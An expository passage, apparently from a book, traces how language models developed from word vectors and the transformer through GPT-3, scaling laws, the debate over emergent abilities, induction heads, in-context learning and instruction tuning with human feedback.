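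Each word had a single vector, so "bat" had the same one in a baseball report as in a book about caves. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, noted that the vectors also ignored word order, and that those for "Air" and "Canada" could not easily be combined into one for the airline. So word vectors reduced the need for labels without removing it. A developer classifying film reviews could feed the vectors into a new network, but that network still had to learn from labelled reviews how words together express an opinion.

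### The transformer

A network has to use context to capture whole sentences. Until 2017 that usually meant a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it as it reads. By the end of a novel, as Keller and Eisenmann put it, the network has had to compress or overwrite the early chapters. Recurrent networks are also slow to train. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network cannot process the thousandth word until it has finished the 999 before it.

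*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that does away with the running list. It keeps a vector for every token in a passage and updates all the vectors together. (A token is a word or a piece of a word. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".) In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and mixes a weighted average of information from those tokens into its vector. The vector for "bat" can therefore take in information from "baseball", however many sentences earlier that word appeared.

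A recurrent layer needs n sequential steps to process a passage of n tokens, because each position depends on the one before it. An attention layer can process all positions at once, so it needs the same small number of steps however long the passage is. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the total work grows as n², because the network compares every pair of positions. But a graphics processor can make those comparisons in parallel.

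The gain is greatest in training, when the whole text is already available. The network can predict every token of a passage in one pass, each from the tokens before it. The program only has to set the attention weights on later tokens to zero, so that no prediction uses the token being predicted or those after it. A passage of 2,048 tokens, the most that OpenAI's GPT-3 could process at once, yields about 2,000 training examples.

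The first transformer was a specialised translation system. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and 36 million English and French pairs, using the translations as labels. The larger version took 3.5 days to train on eight graphics processors and beat every earlier system on the English–German test. Although nothing in the design made the network general, it made training on far more text practical, and only unlabelled text was available in such amounts.

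### Predicting the next token

A language model of the GPT kind outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all positions t. Each term is the image classifier's loss, −log p(y|x), with the earlier tokens in place of the picture and the actual next token in place of the label. The softmax and the training step carry over unchanged. Formally, then, an LLM is also a classifier, as Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, point out. Its categories are the tokens in its vocabulary. AlexNet had 1,000 categories, and OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257.

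AlexNet and GPT-2 differ in what they predict and where their training examples come from. AlexNet predicts a category from the organisers' list, and the process ends there. GPT-2 predicts a token, which is a piece of text like its input, so a program can add the token to the text and run the network again. Its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, which is enough to spell any text, and there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, so the fixed list of outputs puts no practical limit on the answers. GPT-2's training examples need no annotators, because every text already contains its own next words.

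Guessing the next word is a broader task than it sounds, because the knowledge it takes varies from one sentence to the next. Here are four made-up examples.

| Text so far | Likely next word | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The books on the old table | are (not "is") | Grammar |
| The capital of Norway is | Oslo | A fact |
| Ana had 17 eggs and broke 5, which left | 12 | Arithmetic |
| Sam didn't see Mia move his hat from the drawer to the shelf, so he looked in the | drawer | What Sam believes |

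Suppose a network has learnt only that the last sentence needs a noun. It might give "drawer" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it has also learnt that such sentences tend to name a place already mentioned, it might split the probability evenly between "drawer" and "shelf", which would cut the loss to 0.69. If it also takes account of what Sam saw, it could raise the probability of "drawer" to 95% and cut the loss to 0.05.

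No single cue predicts words across a large and varied body of text as well as grass predicted cows in the pictures, because a network that has mastered grammar will still do badly on words that depend on facts or arithmetic. However, the loss depends only on the probability the network gives the right word, not on how it arrived at that probability. The rule "name the place mentioned first" also produces "drawer", and it would work well if the first place mentioned were the right answer in most such sentences in the training text.

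### GPT-1 and BERT

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next token (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). The model, now known as GPT-1, had 117 million parameters. Pretraining, the broad first stage, made 100 passes through more than 7,000 unpublished books, including fantasy and romance novels.

In the second stage, the team added a new last layer to the pretrained network for each task, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and fine-tuned the whole network on that task's labelled examples. The results were the best published on nine of the 12 tasks. In a closer comparison on eight tasks, GPT-1 had an average score of 74.7, while the same network trained only on the labelled examples averaged 59.9. A recurrent network with the same pretraining averaged 69.1, so the pretraining contributed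 more than the transformer design.

GPT-1 could use only the words to the left of each position, which is a handicap when judging a complete sentence. Google's BERT used the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the network to fill them in. For example, the network could use "mouse" to complete "the ___ chased the mouse". The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT also learnt to tell whether one stretch of text had followed another in the original document, and a program can generate the labels for this task.

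BERT still needed examples labelled by people for each task, and fine-tuning produced a separate model for each one. The standard labelled sets ranged from 2,500 to 392,000 examples. But fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, and BERT performed better with a few thousand labels than earlier systems had. On the 2,500-example set, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 70.1%, compared with 56.0% for GPT-1 and 61.7% for the best earlier system.

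The labelled stage could also introduce shortcuts, such as BERT's word-overlap rule, which pretraining on 3.3 billion words had not prevented.

### GPT-2 and T5

By this point a network needed labels mainly to learn which task to do and what form the answer should take. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tried to do without them. They called the systems of the time "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and suspected that training on one task from one source was a major cause. Their alternative relied on people often writing a task together with its answer. One page in their training text contained "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by "I'm not a fool" in brackets, and predicting the words in the brackets takes some knowledge of French.

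To get varied text of reasonable quality, the team collected web pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with a score of at least three from other users, so Reddit's voters did some of the sorting that paid workers had done for ImageNet. The collection contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

The largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. On a test of questions about short passages, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without training on any of the test's roughly 127,000 labelled examples. It needed only a suitable piece of text to continue, and people needed labels only to measure how well it did. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 fell short of the best specialised systems on such tasks and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

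Later that year, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) returned to labelled data in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, but wrote the labels as ordinary text. Their model, Google's T5, does every task by producing one text from another. Its input begins with a cue such as "translate English to German:". If one sentence follows from another, T5 outputs the word "entailment", whereas BERT would have needed an output layer specific to the task. T5 could therefore use the same output layer and loss function for translation, summarisation and classification. It had up to 11 billion parameters and Google pretrained it on about 750 gigabytes of web text, but its best scores still came after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

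### The size of the training signal

One way to compare this kind of training with ImageNet's is to count the information in the correct answers. An answer chosen from K options carries at most log₂ K bits on average, so an ImageNet label carries at most ten. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 reused GPT-2's vocabulary, as *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) notes, so each token was one of about 50,000.

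ImageNet: 1.28 million × 10 bits ≈ 13 million bits

GPT-3: 300 billion × 15.6 bits ≈ 4.7 trillion bits

GPT-3's text supplied up to 370,000 times as many bits of information as AlexNet's labels. Per parameter, the gap is smaller but still large, at about 27 bits for GPT-3 and 0.2 for AlexNet. GPT-3's training also made less than one full pass over most of its text, while AlexNet's made about 90 passes over the same pictures.

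Both figures are upper bounds, and the one for text greatly overstates the useful information. A token carries 15.6 bits only if the earlier text doesn't help predict it. GPT-1's average loss on its books was 4.2 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among 18.4 equally likely tokens. So even a fairly weak model can predict almost three-quarters of the 15.6 bits from earlier text.

Much of the remainder is of no use for other tasks. For example, a network can only memorise the digits of a stranger's phone number, because they are nearly unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into the part that an observer with limited computing power can learn as structure and the part that stays unpredictable to that observer. Only the learnable structure might help with other tasks. Repetition also reduces the value of text, since the thousandth page to mention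 that Oslo is the capital of Norway adds almost nothing. Finally, the loss weights every token equally, as the GPT-3 paper acknowledges, so mispredicting a comma can increase the loss as much as mispredicting the dose in a medical sentence.

An ImageNet photograph contains far more than ten bits of information, but the classifier is trained to predict only its label. The calculation therefore does not show that text contains more information than pictures.

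### How the two kinds of data were chosen

Text collections usually begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that produces about 20 terabytes of text a month. Raffel and colleagues found that most of this text was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish rather than prose. Checking it by hand would have been too expensive, so programs select what to keep, with no equivalent of ImageNet's list of nouns or the workers who voted on its images.

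Programs filtered T5's training text using simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped any page that had fewer than five sentences, a word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled collections it already considered good. People chose these rules, just as they chose ImageNet's categories. The rule about curly brackets left T5 with very little code to learn from, and developers now add code on purpose.

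The remaining text is still far more varied than ImageNet. Every ImageNet example has the same 1,000 possible labels, while a web collection contains recipes, quarrels, court rulings and instructions for mending bicycles. But the collection is not a fair sample of what people know, because it favours whatever people put online, which for years was mostly in English. *Data Mixture Inference* estimated the mix of languages in OpenAI's data from its tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. This works because a tokeniser builds its vocabulary from the strings that occur most often in its data. The estimated share of non-English text was 3.2% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

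Text gets copied between websites, so developers also have to remove duplicates. Raffel and colleagues kept one copy of any three-sentence stretch that occurred more than once, and OpenAI removed near-copies of whole documents. When training GPT-3, OpenAI then repeated the text it valued most. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the model's collection but only 60% of what it trained on. Training covered less than half of those pages but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

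Errors also mean something different in next-token prediction. An ImageNet label is wrong if the picture shows something else, but the target in next-token prediction is whatever the writer wrote, so it is always correct in a sense, even on a page arguing that the Earth is flat. The filters selected text by form and style, so a well-written falsehood would pass them. A model trained this way learns what people are likely to write in a given context, which is often true, but the loss does not depend on whether it is.

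### Pretraining sets in 2025 and 2026

Pretraining sets have since grown to roughly 30 to 60 times the size of GPT-3's. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, reports 8.2 trillion tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 10.6 trillion, *K2-V2* (2025) about 12 trillion, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) 17 trillion. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish such figures.

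Web pages, code and mathematics appear in all of these sets, and most developers add books and scientific papers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on a model from the Russian company Yandex, also lists legal codes, clinical guidelines and text extracted from scanned documents. The filters have become more elaborate. SK Telecom used rules to remove poor pages, then used models to score the quality of the rest. It also graded texts by difficulty so that it could train on them in a planned order. For K2-V2, removing duplicates from 99 releases of Common Crawl left about 3.5 trillion words of English.

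The biggest change is synthetic text, which language models write for other models to train on. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small model to rewrite web pages, some as questions and answers, and to write short textbook chapters, often with exercises. A supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages. If all the synthetic text went into the 20-trillion-token collection from which Trinity Large's training text came, it made up about 40% of that collection. The K2-V2 team instead preferred natural text for pretraining, to keep the model close to what people write, and added more synthetic text in later stages.

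*It's All Training* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, an entirely synthetic training set built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it scored higher on a test of factual accuracy than models of the same size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. When asked about people or things outside those articles, one of the models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. With training text of this kind, as with the labelled datasets of 2012, somebody decides in advance what the examples should teach.

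### What a child hears

The GPT-3 paper acknowledges that the model is trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. Recordings from American homes suggest that young children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child would have heard between 24 and 84 million words by age 12. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, based their limit of 100 million words on the yearly estimate.

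*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that one web collection contains 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 0.7 words per token. At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 210 billion words, roughly 2,500 to 9,000 times as many as the child has heard. If Trinity Large's tokens are about as long, it was trained on 140,000 to 500,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

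These ratios are so large that better estimates of how many words children hear would hardly matter. A child becomes a fluent speaker on a tiny fraction of the words used to train a transformer on next-token prediction, so this training uses text very inefficiently.

It is much less clear that children learn better from words alone, because no child learns that way. A child sees the cat, pulls its tail, asks for it by name and is corrected if the name is wrong. Evolution may also have given children a head start that a network with random weights lacks. Children and GPT-3 also learn different things, since GPT-3's training text covers far more law, chemistry and French than any 12-year-old knows. In BabyLM's first round, in 2023, the best entries did nearly as well on tests of English grammar as models trained on vastly more text, which suggests that models use much of the extra text to learn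 facts and rarer skills.

The small synthetic collections do not close the gap either. A model can learn from fewer tokens when another model has generated its training text, but that other model had presumably trained on trillions of tokens.

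## One model for many tasks, 2019 to 2022

BERT needed fine-tuning on labelled examples before it could sort letters into happy and sad ones. Between 2019 and 2022, developers found that a large language model could take its task from a short piece of text, called a prompt, much as a 12-year-old can sort the letters after a single sentence of instruction. One set of weights could then translate, add numbers and answer quiz questions.

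### Putting the task into words

A specialised classifier estimates p(output | input). The formula omits the task because the labels and the last layer have already fixed it. Radford and colleagues pointed out in their GPT-2 paper that a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same newspaper article might need translating or summarising. They solved this by putting the task into words next to the input.

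To get a summary, OpenAI's researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article and let GPT-2 continue. The hint works because people online often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary. The results scored 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 15.0 without the hint. The hint did steer GPT-2 towards summarising, but the summaries were poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and its first three scored 31.6.

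For translation, the prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new sentence and an equals sign. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. But GPT-2 had learnt its French from only about 10 megabytes of text, which remained after the team tried to remove every page that was not in English. It answered only 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions set correctly. On questions about a passage, it scored 55, against 89 for people, and it often answered a "who" question with a name from the passage.

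OpenAI's *Better language models* calls all these results "zero-shot", meaning that GPT-2 was not trained on data made for the task. The term later narrowed to mean prompts without examples, which would exclude the translation test.

### GPT-3 and its specialist rivals

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested it with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The paper used the term "in-context learning" for picking up a task from the prompt this way.

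Examples can help by showing what form the answer should take. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that the next word is the last, so a language model may supply one that would fit in the middle of a longer sentence. Without examples, GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2%, already above the previous record of 68.0%. Several fill-in-the-blank examples raised it to 86.4%, but a single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one was too few to make the pattern clear.

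GPT-3's results against systems fine-tuned for a single test were very uneven. The scores below are percentages, with partial credit on CoQA, QuAC and DROP for answers that overlap with the right one.

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
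| Natural Questions (facts, often obscure) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| QuAC (a student questioning a teacher) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (secondary-school English exams) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (counting and sums over a passage) | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The best earlier systems on TriviaQA and Natural Questions could search 21 million documents for answers, which GPT-3 could not do. This makes GPT-3's higher score on TriviaQA more impressive. On RACE and DROP, GPT-3 scored far below the best systems.

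SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, is a fairer overall measure. With 32 examples of each task in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. A BERT model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. So in 2020 a general model could roughly match the specialised models of 2018 with a tiny fraction of their labelled examples, but the newest specialised models were far ahead. GPT-3 did worst at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt didn't help much. It was weak in general at comparing sentences, which the networks tested on HANS also had to do.

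Some of the tests were new, so GPT-3 was very unlikely to have seen them in training. It got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating incorrectly rather than misremembering answers. In another test, it had to recover words with stray characters between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. It never learnt to reverse a word, perhaps because its tokens are chunks of words rather than letters.

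The paper also gives a reason to expect prompted models to take fewer shortcuts. A model that never trains on a test's own dataset cannot learn that dataset's quirks, though it would still learn misleading patterns that are common on the web.

### The scaling laws

OpenAI had good reason to think a larger GPT-2 would be better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* measured the next-token loss of transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither the amount of text nor the training time held a model back, the loss followed a power law:

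L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vectors for tokens and positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. For models the size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the formula gives losses of about 2.30 and 1.60. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, these correspond to typical probabilities of 10% and 20% for the actual next token. The loss followed similar laws as the amount of text or computation grew, and the trend for computation continued with little deviation over a further factor of 100 in GPT-3's training.

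A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out. They fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the costs of having too few parameters and too little text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

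The 2020 laws had implied that ten times the computation should go into a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous amount. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which the earlier study had lowered on the same timetable in every run, understating how well short runs could do. To test their result, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

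A scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements, and nobody has derived these curves from a theory of how networks learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local models, since the slope can differ from one range to another. The 2020 paper reported that its own formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to fail by then.

The laws also predict only the average loss on text. A developer cannot use them to predict whether the next model will be able to add three-digit numbers, because the same drop in average loss can come from better arithmetic or better punctuation. The paper warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

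### Do abilities appear suddenly?

GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to improve abruptly with model size. A version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, compared with 80.2% for the full model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

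"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" discusses a task on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. OpenAI had suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM reads the same way, but it scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters. Failure at one size was therefore poor evidence that the method could not work.

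*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

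"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability came from the way answers were scored. When GPT-3 models' arithmetic was scored by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets showed that the small models scored slightly above chance even when the whole answer had to be correct. In BIG-Bench, a set of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The paper also made image networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough score.

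Wei and colleagues had already found part of this themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved in small models while their accuracy stayed at chance. So the two sides agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what it means. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the strict score is often the one a user cares about. Quanta Magazine reported another objection, made by the computer scientist Tianshi Li, that the argument does not explain how to predict when a strict score will jump.

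Smoother scores don't always remove the jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability models gave to the right answer on MMLU. This measure has no threshold, but it too began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a small Qwen model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the text, the copies split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it never learnt to give a valid answer, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The split also appeared in the loss. A model three times as large reliably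 scored in the higher group. Most developers can afford to train only one model of each size, so a gradual rise in the odds of success would look like a sudden new ability. The skill in this test was mainly answering in the right format, though Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests of addition.

Scoring explains many of the famous jumps, but probably not all. The clearest evidence of real jumps comes from watching a single model learn to copy from its prompt.

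### Inside in-context learning

A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each. In each head, the current token and every earlier token produce a list of numbers called a key, and the current token also produces a list called a query. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. The second head in the pair is called an induction head.

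In the sequence A B C A B, the next token should be C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this example to show why one attention head is not enough to predict it. The token C has to carry a record that B came before it, or a head at the later B could not locate C. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds that record.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Match with the query "B" |
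|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

In a later layer, the induction head works on position 5. Its query there looks for a token that came after a B, and its keys come from the records in the third column. Only position 3 matches, so the head attends to it and copies its token, which raises the probability of C. The same two steps work for any tokens, so a model that has never seen the surname "Quillfeather" in training can complete it if it has appeared once earlier on the page.

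The copying is more exact when the matching score is larger. If position 3 scores 6 and the others 0, the softmax gives it e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99% of the attention. If it scores 1, it gets 40%, and the rest goes to tokens that followed something else. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit with softer attention can blend predictions from longer and shorter matches in the context. Older language models, which counted word sequences, used similar blends to handle sequences they had never seen.

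Induction heads appear abruptly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models with saved copies from throughout training. Each size had ten training runs, which differed in their random starting weights. The models had to predict what came after the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8. The probability of "9" stayed tiny for thousands of steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This rise came earlier on average in larger models, and it never came in some of the smallest.

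The team then replaced the attention patterns of some heads in the last copy that failed with those from the first copy that succeeded. Changing 16 heads restored most of the missing ability, and both previous-token heads and copying heads were necessary. The measure was a plain probability, so the scoring method cannot explain the jump. However, copying digits is a much simpler skill than most of those in the dispute.

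Removing heads is another way to test what they do. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) had models repeat lists in order from a few examples. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that these heads contribute to copying in eight small models. But removing the non-attention part of the same layer did at least as much damage, so the heads are only part of the mechanism.

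Copying also cannot explain how a model completes a prompt like "sea = mer, dog = chien, cat =", because the answer, "chat", does not appear in the prompt. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into French". Across 12 models, few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that function-vector heads appear later than induction heads. Induction heads now look like an early stage of in-context learning, though after 2022 people often described them as the whole of it.

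### Which training data produce it

Researchers cannot easily rerun GPT-3's pretraining with different text, so the best evidence on why in-context learning appears comes from small transformers and artificial data. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then one more character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or look for it among the eight examples. The team then tested the network on new characters with arbitrary labels, which it could get right only by using the examples.

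The network's strategy depended on its training data. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be labelled also appeared three times among the eight examples, much as a name may recur within one chapter of a book and then not appear again. The more bursty sequences there were, the better the network learnt from context. More kinds of character also helped, because memorising them all became harder.

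When every character was equally common, the network tended to be good at one strategy and bad at the other. It learnt both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies falling roughly in proportion to 1/rank. Word frequencies in natural languages follow about the same curve. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn from context, so the transformer design mattered too. The training examples were all labelled, so in-context learning doesn't require unlabelled text, but ordinary text is naturally bursty and long-tailed.

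"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels on the examples in prompts with random ones, and the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. Those models were evidently using the examples to recognise the task and its format. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google swapped the labels, so that favourable reviews were marked "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Large models followed the swapped labels, while small models ignored the change.

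Allan Raventós and colleagues at Stanford put the question in mathematical form in 2023. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples of a linear rule,

y = w · x + noise

where x and w are lists of eight numbers. Each sequence had one hidden w, drawn from a fixed pool of M tasks. A network could do well in two ways. It could memorise the pool and predict with an average of its tasks, weighted by how well each fitted the examples. This is the best possible strategy on the training tasks. Or it could work out w from the examples themselves using ridge regression, a standard formula that also works for tasks outside the pool:

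ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

With a small pool of training tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorised the pool and failed on new tasks. Once the pool passed a threshold, around 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) tasks for the main network, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible. The threshold depended on the network's size and training settings. The result is surprising because memorising would still have given a lower training loss, so the networks generalised by falling short of the best solution to their training problem.

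The test tasks were new only in a narrow sense, since each was still a linear rule with eight inputs. The study shows that varied training can produce a general method within a family of tasks, but not that GPT-3 could learn any task from a prompt. It also raises the question of how a network with fixed weights could fit a linear rule. One proposal is that attention layers can imitate steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) lists this among several competing accounts, along with induction heads. These two accounts could both be right, for different tasks.

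### Training models to follow instructions

GPT-3 was awkward to use. If a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests, because such lists appear on the web. Instruction tuning fixes this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer.

For FLAN, a 2021 model, a team led by Jason Wei at Google took 62 existing datasets, rewrote the examples as instructions and sorted the datasets into 12 groups of related tasks. To test the model on translation, for example, they left all the translation datasets out of the tuning. The 137-billion-parameter model beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 on several of these, including some that involve comparing sentences. The average on held-out tasks was 55% when the team tuned with instructions and about 37% when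 they tuned on the same data without them.

Wei and colleagues reported that FLAN's tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. But this limit did not apply to all models. The same year, Victor Sanh and colleagues released T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on nine of 11 held-out datasets. The examples for both models came largely from labelled datasets that people had made to train specialised models, and were now used to teach a model to follow instructions in general.

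Most people, though, were not asking GPT-3 to do benchmark tasks. They wanted stories, advice and ideas, for which there is no single right answer. For InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used about 40 contractors and worked in three stages. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a better answer a and a worse answer b, its loss is

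−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

For example, if the better answer scores one point higher, the reward model assigns a 73% probability that a person would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

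Contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, on conversations.

The tuning was less powerful than these numbers suggest. When the team gave GPT-3 a carefully written few-shot prompt, InstructGPT's win rate dropped to 71%, so part of its advantage was that people no longer had to write such prompts. The tuning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the tuning data, an ability that must have come mostly from pretraining. On some standard tests, including DROP and translation from French, early versions did worse than GPT-3. In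 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

Most of the knowledge and skill therefore came from pretraining, and the tuning made it much easier to use. FLAN's wins over few-shot GPT-3 suggest that tuning can also improve some skills. (Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which became common from 2024, goes further in that direction.)

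### Foundation models

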